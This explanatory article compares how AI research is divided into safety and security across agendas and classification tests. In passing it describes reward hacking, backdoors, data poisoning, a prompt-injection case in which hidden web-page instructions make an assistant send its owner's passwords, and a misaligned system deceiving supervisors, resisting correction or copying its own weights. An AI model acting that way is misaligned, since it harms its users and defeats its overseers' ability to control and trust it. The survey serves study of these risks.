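# Safety and Security as a Way of Classifying AI Research

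## What safety, security and the four research areas mean

Researchers often divide work on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into two fields. AI safety, in the narrow sense, aims to prevent accidents, which are unintended harms arising from the design, training or use of a system. AI security aims to resist attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail, misbehave or give up something it should protect. Much of the research goes on under other names, including value alignment, robustness, fairness and long-term AGI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. How do these four areas fit into the division between safety and security?

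Engineers in other industries were distinguishing safety from security decades before the question came up for AI, but they did not all define the difference in the same way.

### The older engineering distinction

In aviation, safety work deals with worn parts, bad weather and pilots' mistakes, while security work deals with hijackers and bombs. A locked cockpit door keeps out a hijacker, but it also keeps out a crew member trying to reach a pilot who has collapsed. Karanikas (2018), drawing on earlier work by Dahlstrom and Dekker, uses the locked door as an example of a conflict between the two aims.

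The nuclear field separates safety and security more sharply. Nuclear safety covers reactor accidents and the release of radiation, while nuclear security covers theft of material, sabotage and break-ins. Qi, Huang and colleagues recount in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that governments dealt with the two separately in negotiations and treaties, and that legal frameworks and information-sharing practices also grew apart. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the safety and security communities would benefit from more collaboration.

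The international guide for writers of safety standards defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) starts from this definition. Regulators in Britain and Australia treat a risk as tolerable once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit, according to *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of how engineers design safety-critical systems and argue that they are safe.

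Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992) tried to define both safety and security. In the wording that Gleirscher and Kugele quote, a computer service is safety-critical if its behaviour could cause "absolute harm" to things for which its operator is responsible, and security-critical if it could cause relative harm but never absolute harm. Gleirscher and Kugele treat these as degrees of severity. A controller that lets a chemical tank burst would do absolute harm. A leaked tender price is more naturally a relative harm, since the firm is worse off only relative to a rival who has read it.

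The quoted definitions do not mention an attacker. Under them, a controller that bursts the tank because a saboteur reprogrammed it is still safety-critical, and a service that leaks prices because of a programmer's mistake is still security-critical. Karanikas nevertheless reports that Burns and his co-authors separate safety from security by whether anyone intended the consequences, a rule that the quoted definitions do not contain.

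In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and found that both words changed meaning considerably from one context to another. They thought this especially troublesome for critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to agree on which risks somebody is covering. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. As Karanikas explains, the framework classifies risks by whether they are malicious or accidental and whether they come from the system or its surroundings. Security risks are malicious and come from the surroundings, while safety risks are accidental and come from the system.

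Many risks fit neither description. A flood that disables a power station is accidental but comes from outside. An employee who sabotages the turbines acts maliciously and may already be inside the system, depending on where one draws its boundary. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet found inconsistencies and overlaps when they mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto their scheme.

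Gleirscher and Kugele look for what the two notions share. Both fields, on their account, protect an asset from an undesired event that some agent causes. For security the asset might be information, the event unauthorised access and the agent an attacker. For safety the asset is a person or the environment, the event is injury, and the agent is the system itself. A proof that the event can never happen has the same logical form in either case. (Computer scientists add to the muddle here: they call any guarantee that something bad will never happen a "safety property", even when the bad thing is a break-in.)

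### Accidents, attacks and misuse

Accidents can happen without any component failing or anyone intending harm. Gleirscher and Kugele point out that a mobile robot in full working order could kill somebody if its designers gave it no means of stopping early for moving obstacles. Much of the harm that worries AI researchers is similar, because the software does exactly what its training produced.

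An attack comes from an adversary, a person or organisation that wants the system to go wrong and can change tactics in response to a defence. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) says adversaries include hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders, and uses an example from communications to show how much difference an adversary makes.

Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives, *m′*. If CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, noise has corrupted the transmission. This works against noise, but an adversary, Eve, can replace the message with her own, compute its checksum and send both, and Bob's check will pass. A longer checksum would not help, because Eve could compute that too.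 Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that she shares with Bob and that Eve lacks.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people, whereas an attack targets the system itself. One person can do both. Somebody who tricks a chatbot into writing fraudulent emails that it would normally refuse to write has attacked the chatbot, and sending the emails is misuse. Car engineers use the word in a milder sense that doesn't require intent to harm. Zhao lists "foreseeable misuse" among the ordinary concerns of road-vehicle safety standards, where the term would include a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to steer well enough on its own.

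Security researchers normally begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer its customers. One threat model might describe a customer who wants an undeserved refund, knows nothing about the language model's inner workings and can only type messages. Another might describe a foreign intelligence service that wants to copy the language model, knows how the company built it and has recruited an employee. A filter on incoming messages might stop the customer but would not stop the intelligence service, so a claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker.

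### The security triad

Security engineers group the things worth protecting under confidentiality, integrity and availability, often called the CIA triad, and all three have counterparts in AI. Using definitions from the literature on dependable computing, Gleirscher and Kugele define confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised access, integrity as the absence of unauthorised influence, and availability as the system carrying out authorised actions on demand.

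- **Confidentiality.** An attacker questions a model until it reproduces private records from its training data. The leak can be smaller than that. Lin and colleagues mention membership inference, in which the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the data, though for a patient in a study of some stigmatised disease that may be quite enough.
- **Integrity.** An attacker slips erroneous examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Qi and colleagues give this "data poisoning" as a standard case. They add adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err.
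- **Availability.** An attacker floods a hospital's diagnostic model with long, expensive requests until the doctors can no longer get an answer.

Availability is harder to classify as safety or security, because a failed power supply can take the hospital's model offline just as an attacker can. Reliability engineers also use the word for the probability that a system is working at a given moment, regardless of why it might not be.

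### Four areas of research

*Value alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Nobody can write those intentions down in full, so developers have to convey them indirectly. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead for A means about 88 percent. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. Qi and colleagues describe the method as widely used and promising against many everyday failings of language models. It typically fails because the score is an imperfect measure of what people intend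 or value. For example, if the people comparing answers tend to prefer confident ones, training makes the model more confident without making it right more often.

*Robustness* is the ability to keep working when inputs or conditions differ from those of training. A machine-learning model learns patterns from a finite set of examples, and some of those patterns don't hold outside the set. To find out how much an image model depends on such patterns, for example, researchers measure its accuracy on ordinary images, then on the same images with increasing blur, fog or noise, and report how fast the accuracy falls. They may then add such images to the training data and measure again. In a typical failure, a car's pedestrian detector trained mostly on footage from clear days works well in clear weather but misses a person in snow. Under this definition, the conditions can differ for any reason,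 not only weather.

*Fairness* research examines whether a system's errors, benefits and burdens are distributed justly among different groups of people. The usual method is to compute the error rate for each group *g* rather than a single overall rate, for instance P(model reports no cancer | patient has cancer, patient belongs to *g*). Suppose that a screening model misses 4 percent of cancers in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group, and that nine in ten of the patients with cancer belong to the majority. Overall it misses 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 percent. A hospital that looks only at this overall rate may find it acceptable, even though the model is five times as likely to miss cancer in a minority patient who has it. People still have to decide which rates ought to be equal and what to do when equalising one makes another worse, which are questions about justice that measurement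 alone cannot settle.

*Long-term AGI safety* is research on preventing catastrophic harm from AI systems at least as capable as people. Lin and colleagues trace its prominence to the mid-2000s, when discussion centred on whether people could keep such systems controllable and beneficial. Its researchers worry most about a system that very competently pursues a slightly wrong goal and resists correction because correction would interfere with that goal. Testing whether such a system would escape control could be dangerous, so researchers use less capable models as stand-ins. They might give a model a task in a closed test environment, leave it a way to get around its supervisors, and record how often the model uses it. Researchers also look for ways people can supervise tasks that are too difficult for them to check unaided. Long-term AGI safety overlaps heavily with value alignment, which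 many researchers would call its central problem. The long-term work differs in the capability of the systems it considers and the scale of harm a mistake could do.

### Why the sorting matters

Safety engineers and security engineers collect different evidence. According to Zhao, safety engineers analyse hazards, estimate failure rates and check that every dangerous scenario has a countermeasure, while security engineers draw up threat models, trace possible attack paths and try to break in. He is concerned with Chinese, in which engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and adopting *anbao*, a word with overtones of guarding, for security.

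Zhao uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem with the shared word *anquan*. The car's makers claim to have a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs an update that changes the thresholds of the car's perception system. The makers' claim no longer holds, though no hazard on their list has changed. Reviewers who see only an *anquan* problem may ask whether the list was complete but not ask for a threat model or evidence that the update check works. The example is hypothetical, and a competent reviewer might well ask for these anyway. Zhao claims only that a vague word makes this less likely.

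The car example could be used against the distinction, since the attack and the crash are parts of one event. Zhao replies that causes, symptoms and treatments are also connected in medicine, yet doctors still need separate words for them. This reply supports using separate terms, but it is a weaker defence of separate institutions. Menon and Vidalis report that safety and cyber security in Britain have very different systems of regulation and risk assessment, even though a break-in may disable the backup system that a safety assessment relies on.

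Labels also affect who is consulted. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who press for "AI safety" regulation and assume that the phrase includes security. The policymakers they advise come from fields that treat the two separately, so they draft rules that cover accidents but not attacks. Everyone involved could be acting sensibly, yet no security specialist would have been consulted. Labels can also affect funding. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems expressly excluded work on defending such systems against adversaries.

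## How research agendas have grouped the field since 2016

Researchers also draw boundaries when they write agendas, which are papers that list open problems and invite others to work on them. Attacks have changed categories more than any other topic in these agendas. An influential 2016 agenda left them to other researchers, a 2021 agenda spread them across most of its headings, and a 2025 agenda put them mostly under misuse.

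### Accidents by stage of design

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. The paper also gives a narrower definition, which limits the causes to a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, or some other error in implementing machine learning. An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. The paper notes that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean work on accidents.

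They sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective, and even unlimited data and perfect learning would only make the robot better at pursuing it. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, which is a *negative side effect*. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office may disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque, which Amodei and colleagues call *reward hacking*.

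In other cases the designer knows what success would be, but it is impractical to check for it often. The robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. The staff could tell it what to do with each item, but they would soon tire of being asked, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system well when it can only be checked occasionally.

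A system may also have the right objective but inadequate data or an inadequate model. *Safe exploration* concerns what a system tries out as it learns. A robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in a power socket. *Distributional shift* concerns how a system behaves in conditions that differ from those of its training. For example, a robot that learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors might also use them in an office.

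Nobody in these examples wants the vase broken, and the proposed remedies do not depend on predicting an opponent's moves. To discourage side effects, for instance, a designer might penalize the robot by *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's current and starting states. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including changes that people make. It is better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but that baseline works poorly when the robot is holding a heavy box.

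Amodei and colleagues treat distributional shift more mathematically. They write *p*₀ for the distribution of training data and *p*\* for the distribution in use. If the mix of inputs *x* changes but the right answer *y* for any given input does not, then *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), and designers can estimate performance in use by weighting each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). If snowy pictures make up 1 percent of the training data and 10 percent of the pictures in use, each snowy picture gets a weight of ten. The paper warns that the assumption is untestable and that the estimate becomes extremely noisy unless the two distributions are close. The formula is the same whether *p*\* comes from new buildings or unfamiliar accents, as in the paper's examples, or from an attacker who has studied the model. But an attacker could pick inputs that almost never occur in training, which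 would make the weights enormous.

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security among the concerns that the paper does not cover. A list of related problems near the end describes security as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, and has separate entries for "abuse" (misuse), privacy, fairness, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on these subjects and say that many of them overlap with accidents. They put the list under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", so they were almost certainly limiting the scope of one paper rather than placing security outside safety altogether.

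"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has no heading for long-term risk. Amodei and colleagues thought arguing about superintelligent agents was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected the same practical problems to matter more as systems became more capable and took on more important work.

### Three of the problems in real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examined what had gone wrong in real cases that matched three of the five problems. The cases all date from before 2020, so none involves a modern chatbot.

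Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed away from a crosswalk. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed near Williston, Florida, because the system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe count the crashes as exploration because both companies collected data on public roads to improve their software.

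The US National Transportation Safety Board looked beyond the software in both cases. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did, and the driver in Tempe had been looking at a phone. The board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the system but did not. In that case, the board listed overreliance on automation among the causes and found that the car's monitoring of the driver's hands on the wheel did not keep the driver engaged.

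Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' viewing records, and subscribers sued. American law protects video records unusually well, and Netflix cancelled a further contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have given way so readily without that law. They note that screen addiction, a harm with fewer legal consequences, has not yet changed companies' decisions much. They also count harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as the poor pay of people who label disturbing images and the energy used in training.

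Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM's Watson, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help doctors, and it adapted badly to new evidence. When regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases would not have been enough to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme closed as a result, and that no doctor had been confident enough to use it on real patients. However, the drug cannot explain the closure, because they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure.

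The accident framing fits the Watson case best. Watson was trained on a substitute because the real measure of success was unavailable, which is close to the problem Amodei and colleagues described, although the obstacle here was legal as well as financial. No patient was hurt, so the case illustrates the risk of an accident more than an actual accident.

The crashes are harder to fit into the 2016 framework, which defines an accident as unexpected. Raji and Dobbe argue that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public and expected them to fail. One could reply that Uber expected errors in general but not this death. The crashes would then still be accidents, but engineers guided by the five problems would focus on the perception software, while the investigators mainly criticized how people supervised it. A longer list of causes could fix this.

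The Netflix case is a more serious difficulty, although it is partly an unfair test because Amodei and colleagues had expressly left privacy to others. They also described side effects as harms to third parties and wanted systems to respect other people's interests. But they assumed that a designer would want to prevent a harm once somebody pointed it out. A company may knowingly accept harm to people in order to make a better product. It need not be attacking anyone, but "accident" is the wrong word for the harm because the product behaves much as its designers intended. Raji and Dobbe propose letting affected groups help set the safety requirements. Their proposal concerns who has power over a system, which a list of technical faults does not cover.

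### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind used the headings specification, robustness and assurance in *Building safe artificial intelligence*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same terms in its briefs. In CSET's explanation, specification means making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, robustness means keeping the system within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it.

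These categories are properties that a system ought to have, so a failure goes under whichever property was missing, whether or not anybody caused it on purpose. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which bases its categories partly on Ortega and Maini's, puts defences against adversarial examples and poisoned training data under robustness. It also puts incidental failures there, such as using a model in a setting its training did not prepare it for.

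The brief also describes AI safety as technical research to identify and avoid *unintended* behaviour. Deliberate attacks fit this description if only the designer's intentions count, not the attacker's. For example, a fraudster who gets a message past a spam filter causes a result that the filter's designer did not intend. But on this reading nearly every successful attack is unintended behaviour, so the word no longer separates safety from security.

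Assurance covers both accidents and attacks for another reason. An engineer who could see how a model reaches its answers might discover that it relies on a misleading pattern in the data, or that somebody has planted a hidden trigger, without having to know in advance which to look for.

### Attackers inside machine-learning safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) presents its agenda as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list, which Schulman and Steinhardt also co-wrote. It defines safety research in machine learning (ML) as research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on "long-tail" risks, meaning rare events with large consequences. The definition does not mention intent, so it does not exclude attacks or misuse. Taken alone, it would exclude very little useful research,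 and the agenda's structure comes from four headings, each a kind of defence: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in a system's surroundings).

Attackers appear under most of these headings. The robustness section begins with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value. It then discusses attackers who disguise their behaviour to evade intrusion detection systems. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that work on these two problems might merge, because a model that withstands an adversary's worst attacks may also handle unusual events better.

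*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary builds into a model during training, under monitoring. For example, a face-recognition lock might work normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The paper's systemic safety category includes using ML to detect cyberattacks and repair insecure code, since an attacker who controls the software around a model may not need to fool the model itself.

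Even the alignment part of Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda draws on security research. Designers often replace what they want with a measurable proxy. In one boat-racing game, a program earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats instead of finishing the race. Amodei and colleagues would have called this reward hacking and classed it as an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to an adversarial example. When one neural network supplies the score and another is trained to maximise it, the second is rewarded for finding and exploiting errors in the first. Although the harm is accidental, they therefore want designers to borrow from work on attacks by making learned scores robust to adversaries and regularly testing them for loopholes.

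Fairness remains hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues name it as a related area, along with privacy, policy and ethics, but leave it out of their agenda for reasons of scope. They also list fairness among the values that systems should learn, so teaching a machine to be fair would still count as a success within the agenda.

### The current groupings

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly. They group pathways to harm partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent:

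- misuse, where a user intends harm and the developer does not, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack a power station;
- misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving answers that it knows to be wrong but that survive its supervisors' checks;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance;
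- structural risks, where harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

They chose these areas because each calls for different defences. They recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing and gradual release, and think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. The plan therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where a person or an AI system may be working against the defences.

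The word "knowingly" in the definition of misalignment has an unusually broad meaning. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse, meaning a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the system's internal activity, to identify it. One example is a lending system that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups because part of the model responds to their protected status. By contrast, a chatbot that jokes about death when it has no information that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies in the user's circumstances.

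Biased lending is therefore in the same category as systems that deliberately deceive their supervisors. That is odd in a scheme based on bad intent, because a lending model has no intentions in the ordinary sense. The broad meaning of misalignment also divides the 2016 list of accidents between misalignment and mistakes. The robot that hides mess to earn its reward is misaligned, and so is the robot that breaks the vase, since a flawed reward function counts as an intrinsic reason. The robot that puts a wet mop in a socket because it has not learned what sockets do has more plausibly made a mistake.

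Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. The areas also leave out developers who build a system in order to hurt people, because misuse and misalignment are both defined as involving harm that the developer did not want.

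The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February, groups AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, malfunctions as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters, and systemic risks as broader harms to society from the spread of AI. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, unreliability and possible loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks.

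This grouping comes closest to dividing harm by intent, but it separates malfunction from misuse, and an attack on an AI system can involve both. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that cause an AI assistant reading it to send him its owner's passwords. The assistant has then operated outside its intended parameters, and the attacker has intentionally used it to cause harm.

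### Accidents and attacks across the groupings

The groupings compare as follows.

| Grouping | Sorts by | Alignment | Robustness | Fairness | Long-term risk | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Stage of design that went wrong | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight | Distributional shift | Related problem, set aside | No heading; same problems at greater scale | Related problem, set aside |
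| Ortega and Maini | Property the system needs | Specification | Robustness | No heading | No heading | Robustness, in CSET's use of the term |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of defence | Alignment | Robustness | Related area, but also a value to learn | Part of the definition of the field | Robustness, monitoring, systemic safety |
| Shah and colleagues | Who has bad intent, and which defences help | Misalignment | Mistakes or misalignment | Biased decisions under misalignment | Focus of the whole plan | Mostly misuse |
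| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Type of harm | Loss of control, under malfunctions | Unreliability, under malfunctions | No heading | Malfunctions and malicious use | AI-assisted attacks under malicious use; attacks on AI have no heading |

Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a stop sign, either because snow covers it or because a vandal has put stickers on it to fool the car. Amodei and colleagues would treat the first failure as distributional shift and leave the second to security research. Both failures concern robustness under Ortega and Maini's headings, as CSET applies them. Hendrycks and colleagues also put both under robustness, but in separate subsections.

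Under Shah and colleagues' areas, the snow case looks like a mistake, but the vandal case is harder to classify. The vandal is not the car's user, so the definition of misuse does not obviously apply. The definition of a mistake does apply, because the car did not know that it would cause harm and its passenger did not want any, yet Shah and colleagues describe mistakes as cases without an adversary. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the car malfunctioned in both cases, and it is debatable whether the vandal also "used" AI.

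Of the five groupings, only the one from 2016 clearly avoids putting accidental causes, such as snow, under the same main heading as deliberate ones, such as vandalism, because it leaves the deliberate ones out. Finding out how much robustness research concerns attackers means going through it problem by problem, with some rule for telling an attack from an accident. Lin and colleagues instead start with safety and security and place whole areas of research under one or the other.

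## The tests that sort a problem into safety or security

Lin and colleagues sort research by whether anybody intends the harm. Qi and colleagues also sort it by whether the system causes the harm or is harmed, and by whether researchers study average performance or the worst an adversary could do. All these tests classify a driverless car that cannot see in heavy rain as a safety problem. They give different answers for a data leak that nobody intended and for a chatbot that users provoke for fun.

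### The intent test

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present. On their account, a security problem involves something of value, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use.

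They assign research areas as follows:

- **Safety:** alignment with human values, robustness to natural changes in conditions, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), reduction of bias and other ethical risks, emergency shutdown and other controls, and long-term risks from advanced AI.
- **Security:** robustness to adversaries, protection of training data from poisoning, prevention of model theft, access control, continued operation under attack, and a secure supply chain, meaning the outside software, data and models that go into a system.

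Slides from an October 2025 talk on the work of Lin and colleagues shorten the safety list to four "pillars": value alignment, robustness and reliability, fairness and ethics, and long-term AGI safety. The five security domains are adversarial robustness, data and model integrity, privacy and confidentiality, availability, and supply chains. Both lists include robustness. Only the security list includes privacy, even though a model can reveal someone's medical record without being attacked.

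The case for sorting by intent is that different causes need different remedies. In an example from the slides, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the cause was biased training data, or the chatbot made the advice up, its developers should improve the training. If somebody planted instructions in the material the chatbot was reading, the developers should check and filter its inputs. A patient might receive the same advice in both cases. Alice's checksum and authentication code illustrate the same point. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion messages garbled by random noise, but Eve can forge a checksum every time, so Alice needs an authentication code to detect her tampering.

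Intent also comes in degrees. The slides show a spectrum from safety to security, starting with hardware failure and moving through biased training, poor maintenance and the exploitation of known bugs to adversarial examples. Poor maintenance is hard to place because an operator who skips inspections to save money does not want a crash but knows that he has made one more likely.

Another difficulty is that the two definitions are not opposites. Safety is defined as concerning unintended harm to the world, and security as concerning intentional attacks on the system. Misuse without an attack, such as asking an ordinary chatbot for a persuasive letter and then using the letter to defraud a pensioner, fits neither. Lin and colleagues nevertheless put deliberate misuse under security.

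Lin and colleagues also describe the hijacking of a self-driving car as a security breach and the resulting crash as a safety failure. But the hijacker may have wanted the crash, in which case it was not unintended. They seem to call the crash a safety failure because it hurts people outside the car's software, which is a different reason from the one in their definition.

### The direction test

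Qi and colleagues compare safety and security by what people are trying to protect, their threat models, how they frame problems, and how governance and legal liability work. The comparison of threat models contrasts accidents with deliberate attacks, which is close to the intent test. The comparison of what people are trying to protect gives the direction test. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming the world around it, and security work aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Under this test, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem, and tampering with the car's training data is a security problem.

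They then list problems that researchers and policymakers have tended to associate with each field. The safety problems come in two groups:

- **Safe usability** covers robustness to distribution shift, honesty, alignment and interpretability. It also covers calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model that is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers should get about 80 of them right.
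- **Safe operation** means using a system only for tasks it is fit for, preventing people from relying on it too much, and keeping its autonomy within what people can control. Qi and colleagues mention lawyers who cited fictitious cases that ChatGPT had produced.

The security problems follow the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

- **Confidentiality** covers training data, users' conversations, and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot and may want to keep secret.
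- **Integrity** covers the model's behaviour, including its refusal of harmful requests, and also the data, code and weights behind it.
- **Availability** applies both to training and to use. An attacker might poison so much of the data that training produces a useless model, or send a finished model "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to consume as much time and energy as possible.

No problem is on both lists because Qi and colleagues deliberately kept them separate to bring out the main differences, but they say that safety and security overlap in many problems. They also treat fairness differently from Lin and colleagues. Their safety list includes respect for minority groups as one part of alignment, while Lin's slides give fairness its own pillar.

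The direction test often assigns different parts of one event to different fields. If an attacker compromises some property of a system, the system may then behave abnormally and injure somebody. For Qi and colleagues, this event began as a security failure, but the injury is a safety matter. The split is sensible for dividing up work, because one team can protect a car's software while another makes sure that the car stops when its software behaves strangely. It is less helpful to somebody who has to file the whole event under one heading.

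Whether a problem counts as safety or security also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, an employee who sabotages a power station's turbines could be considered inside or outside the system. Lin and colleagues avoid this particular difficulty by counting malicious insiders as adversaries.

### The method test

Accidental risks are fairly stable once engineers have identified them, according to Qi and colleagues, so a large enough set of past failures gives reasonable estimates of future ones. Adversaries keep changing their tactics and look for the weakest point. Researchers who study accidents therefore tend to minimise average loss, and those who study attacks tend to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause. Qi and colleagues put this in words. In standard notation, the two aims are:

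- **average case:** min over *θ* of E[ℓ(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *P*
- **worst case:** min over *θ* of max ℓ(*θ*, *x*), with *x* anywhere in *A*

*θ* stands for the model's adjustable settings and *x* for an input. The loss ℓ(*θ*, *x*) measures how badly a model with settings *θ* handles *x*. *P* is the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and E is the average over inputs drawn from it. *A* is the set of inputs that an adversary can supply, and max is the largest loss over inputs in that set. "Min over *θ*" means choosing the settings that make the quantity after it as small as possible.

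*P* makes common inputs count for more than rare ones. The second expression has no *P*, so an input that nobody would send by chance counts fully if an adversary could send it.

Suppose the loss ℓ is 1 if an online service fails and 0 if it works, and one normal request in a million triggers a fault. The average loss is then 0.000001, or about 10 failures a day at 10 million requests a day. If the requests are independent, the service will fail between 4 and 16 times on about 96% of days, and a company could reasonably plan for that. But an attacker who knows the trigger can make every request fail, so the largest loss is 1.

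Suppose engineers make the trigger ten times rarer in normal traffic without removing it. Accidental failures fall to about one a day, but the attacker's success rate does not change because he supplies the trigger himself.

Including the attacker in the company's average would not make it a reliable forecast, because he chooses how many requests to send. If he sends 100 a day, there will be about 110 failures a day instead of 10, but he may send 100,000 tomorrow if the failures turn out to be profitable. This is why Qi and colleagues think historical data are less useful for predicting attacks.

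Qi and colleagues also point out that people judge success differently in the two cases. Safety engineers may be delighted with a measure that prevents nine accidents in ten, while security researchers largely lose faith in a defence once somebody finds a single reliable way around it. Both standards can be right, as shown by watermarks in AI-generated text, which are hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise the text later. A watermark helps identify text whose users have not tried to hide where it came from. But for any watermarked document there is another with the same meaning and no watermark, which a sufficiently well-informed attacker could find. Qi and colleagues say policymakers have confused the two standards, writing rules that suit the first situation and expecting them to solve the second.

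However, the method test sorts ways of working more reliably than it sorts problems. Engineers design dams for extreme floods even though floods involve no adversary, and a bank may treat some card fraud as a running cost. Qi and colleagues themselves want protection against the worst case wherever failure would be catastrophic. The choice of method therefore depends on how much is at stake as well as on whether there is an adversary.

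Some methods also combine the two. In adversarial training, which Qi and colleagues give as a classic example of the worst-case approach, developers take ordinary training examples, find a small change to each that does the most damage, and train the model on the results. In symbols, they seek the min over *θ* of E[max ℓ(*θ*, *x* + *δ*)], where *δ* is the change and the maximum covers all the changes the developers allow. The loss is a worst case for each example, but developers still average it over examples drawn from *P*. (Training of this kind can make a model worse on ordinary inputs.)

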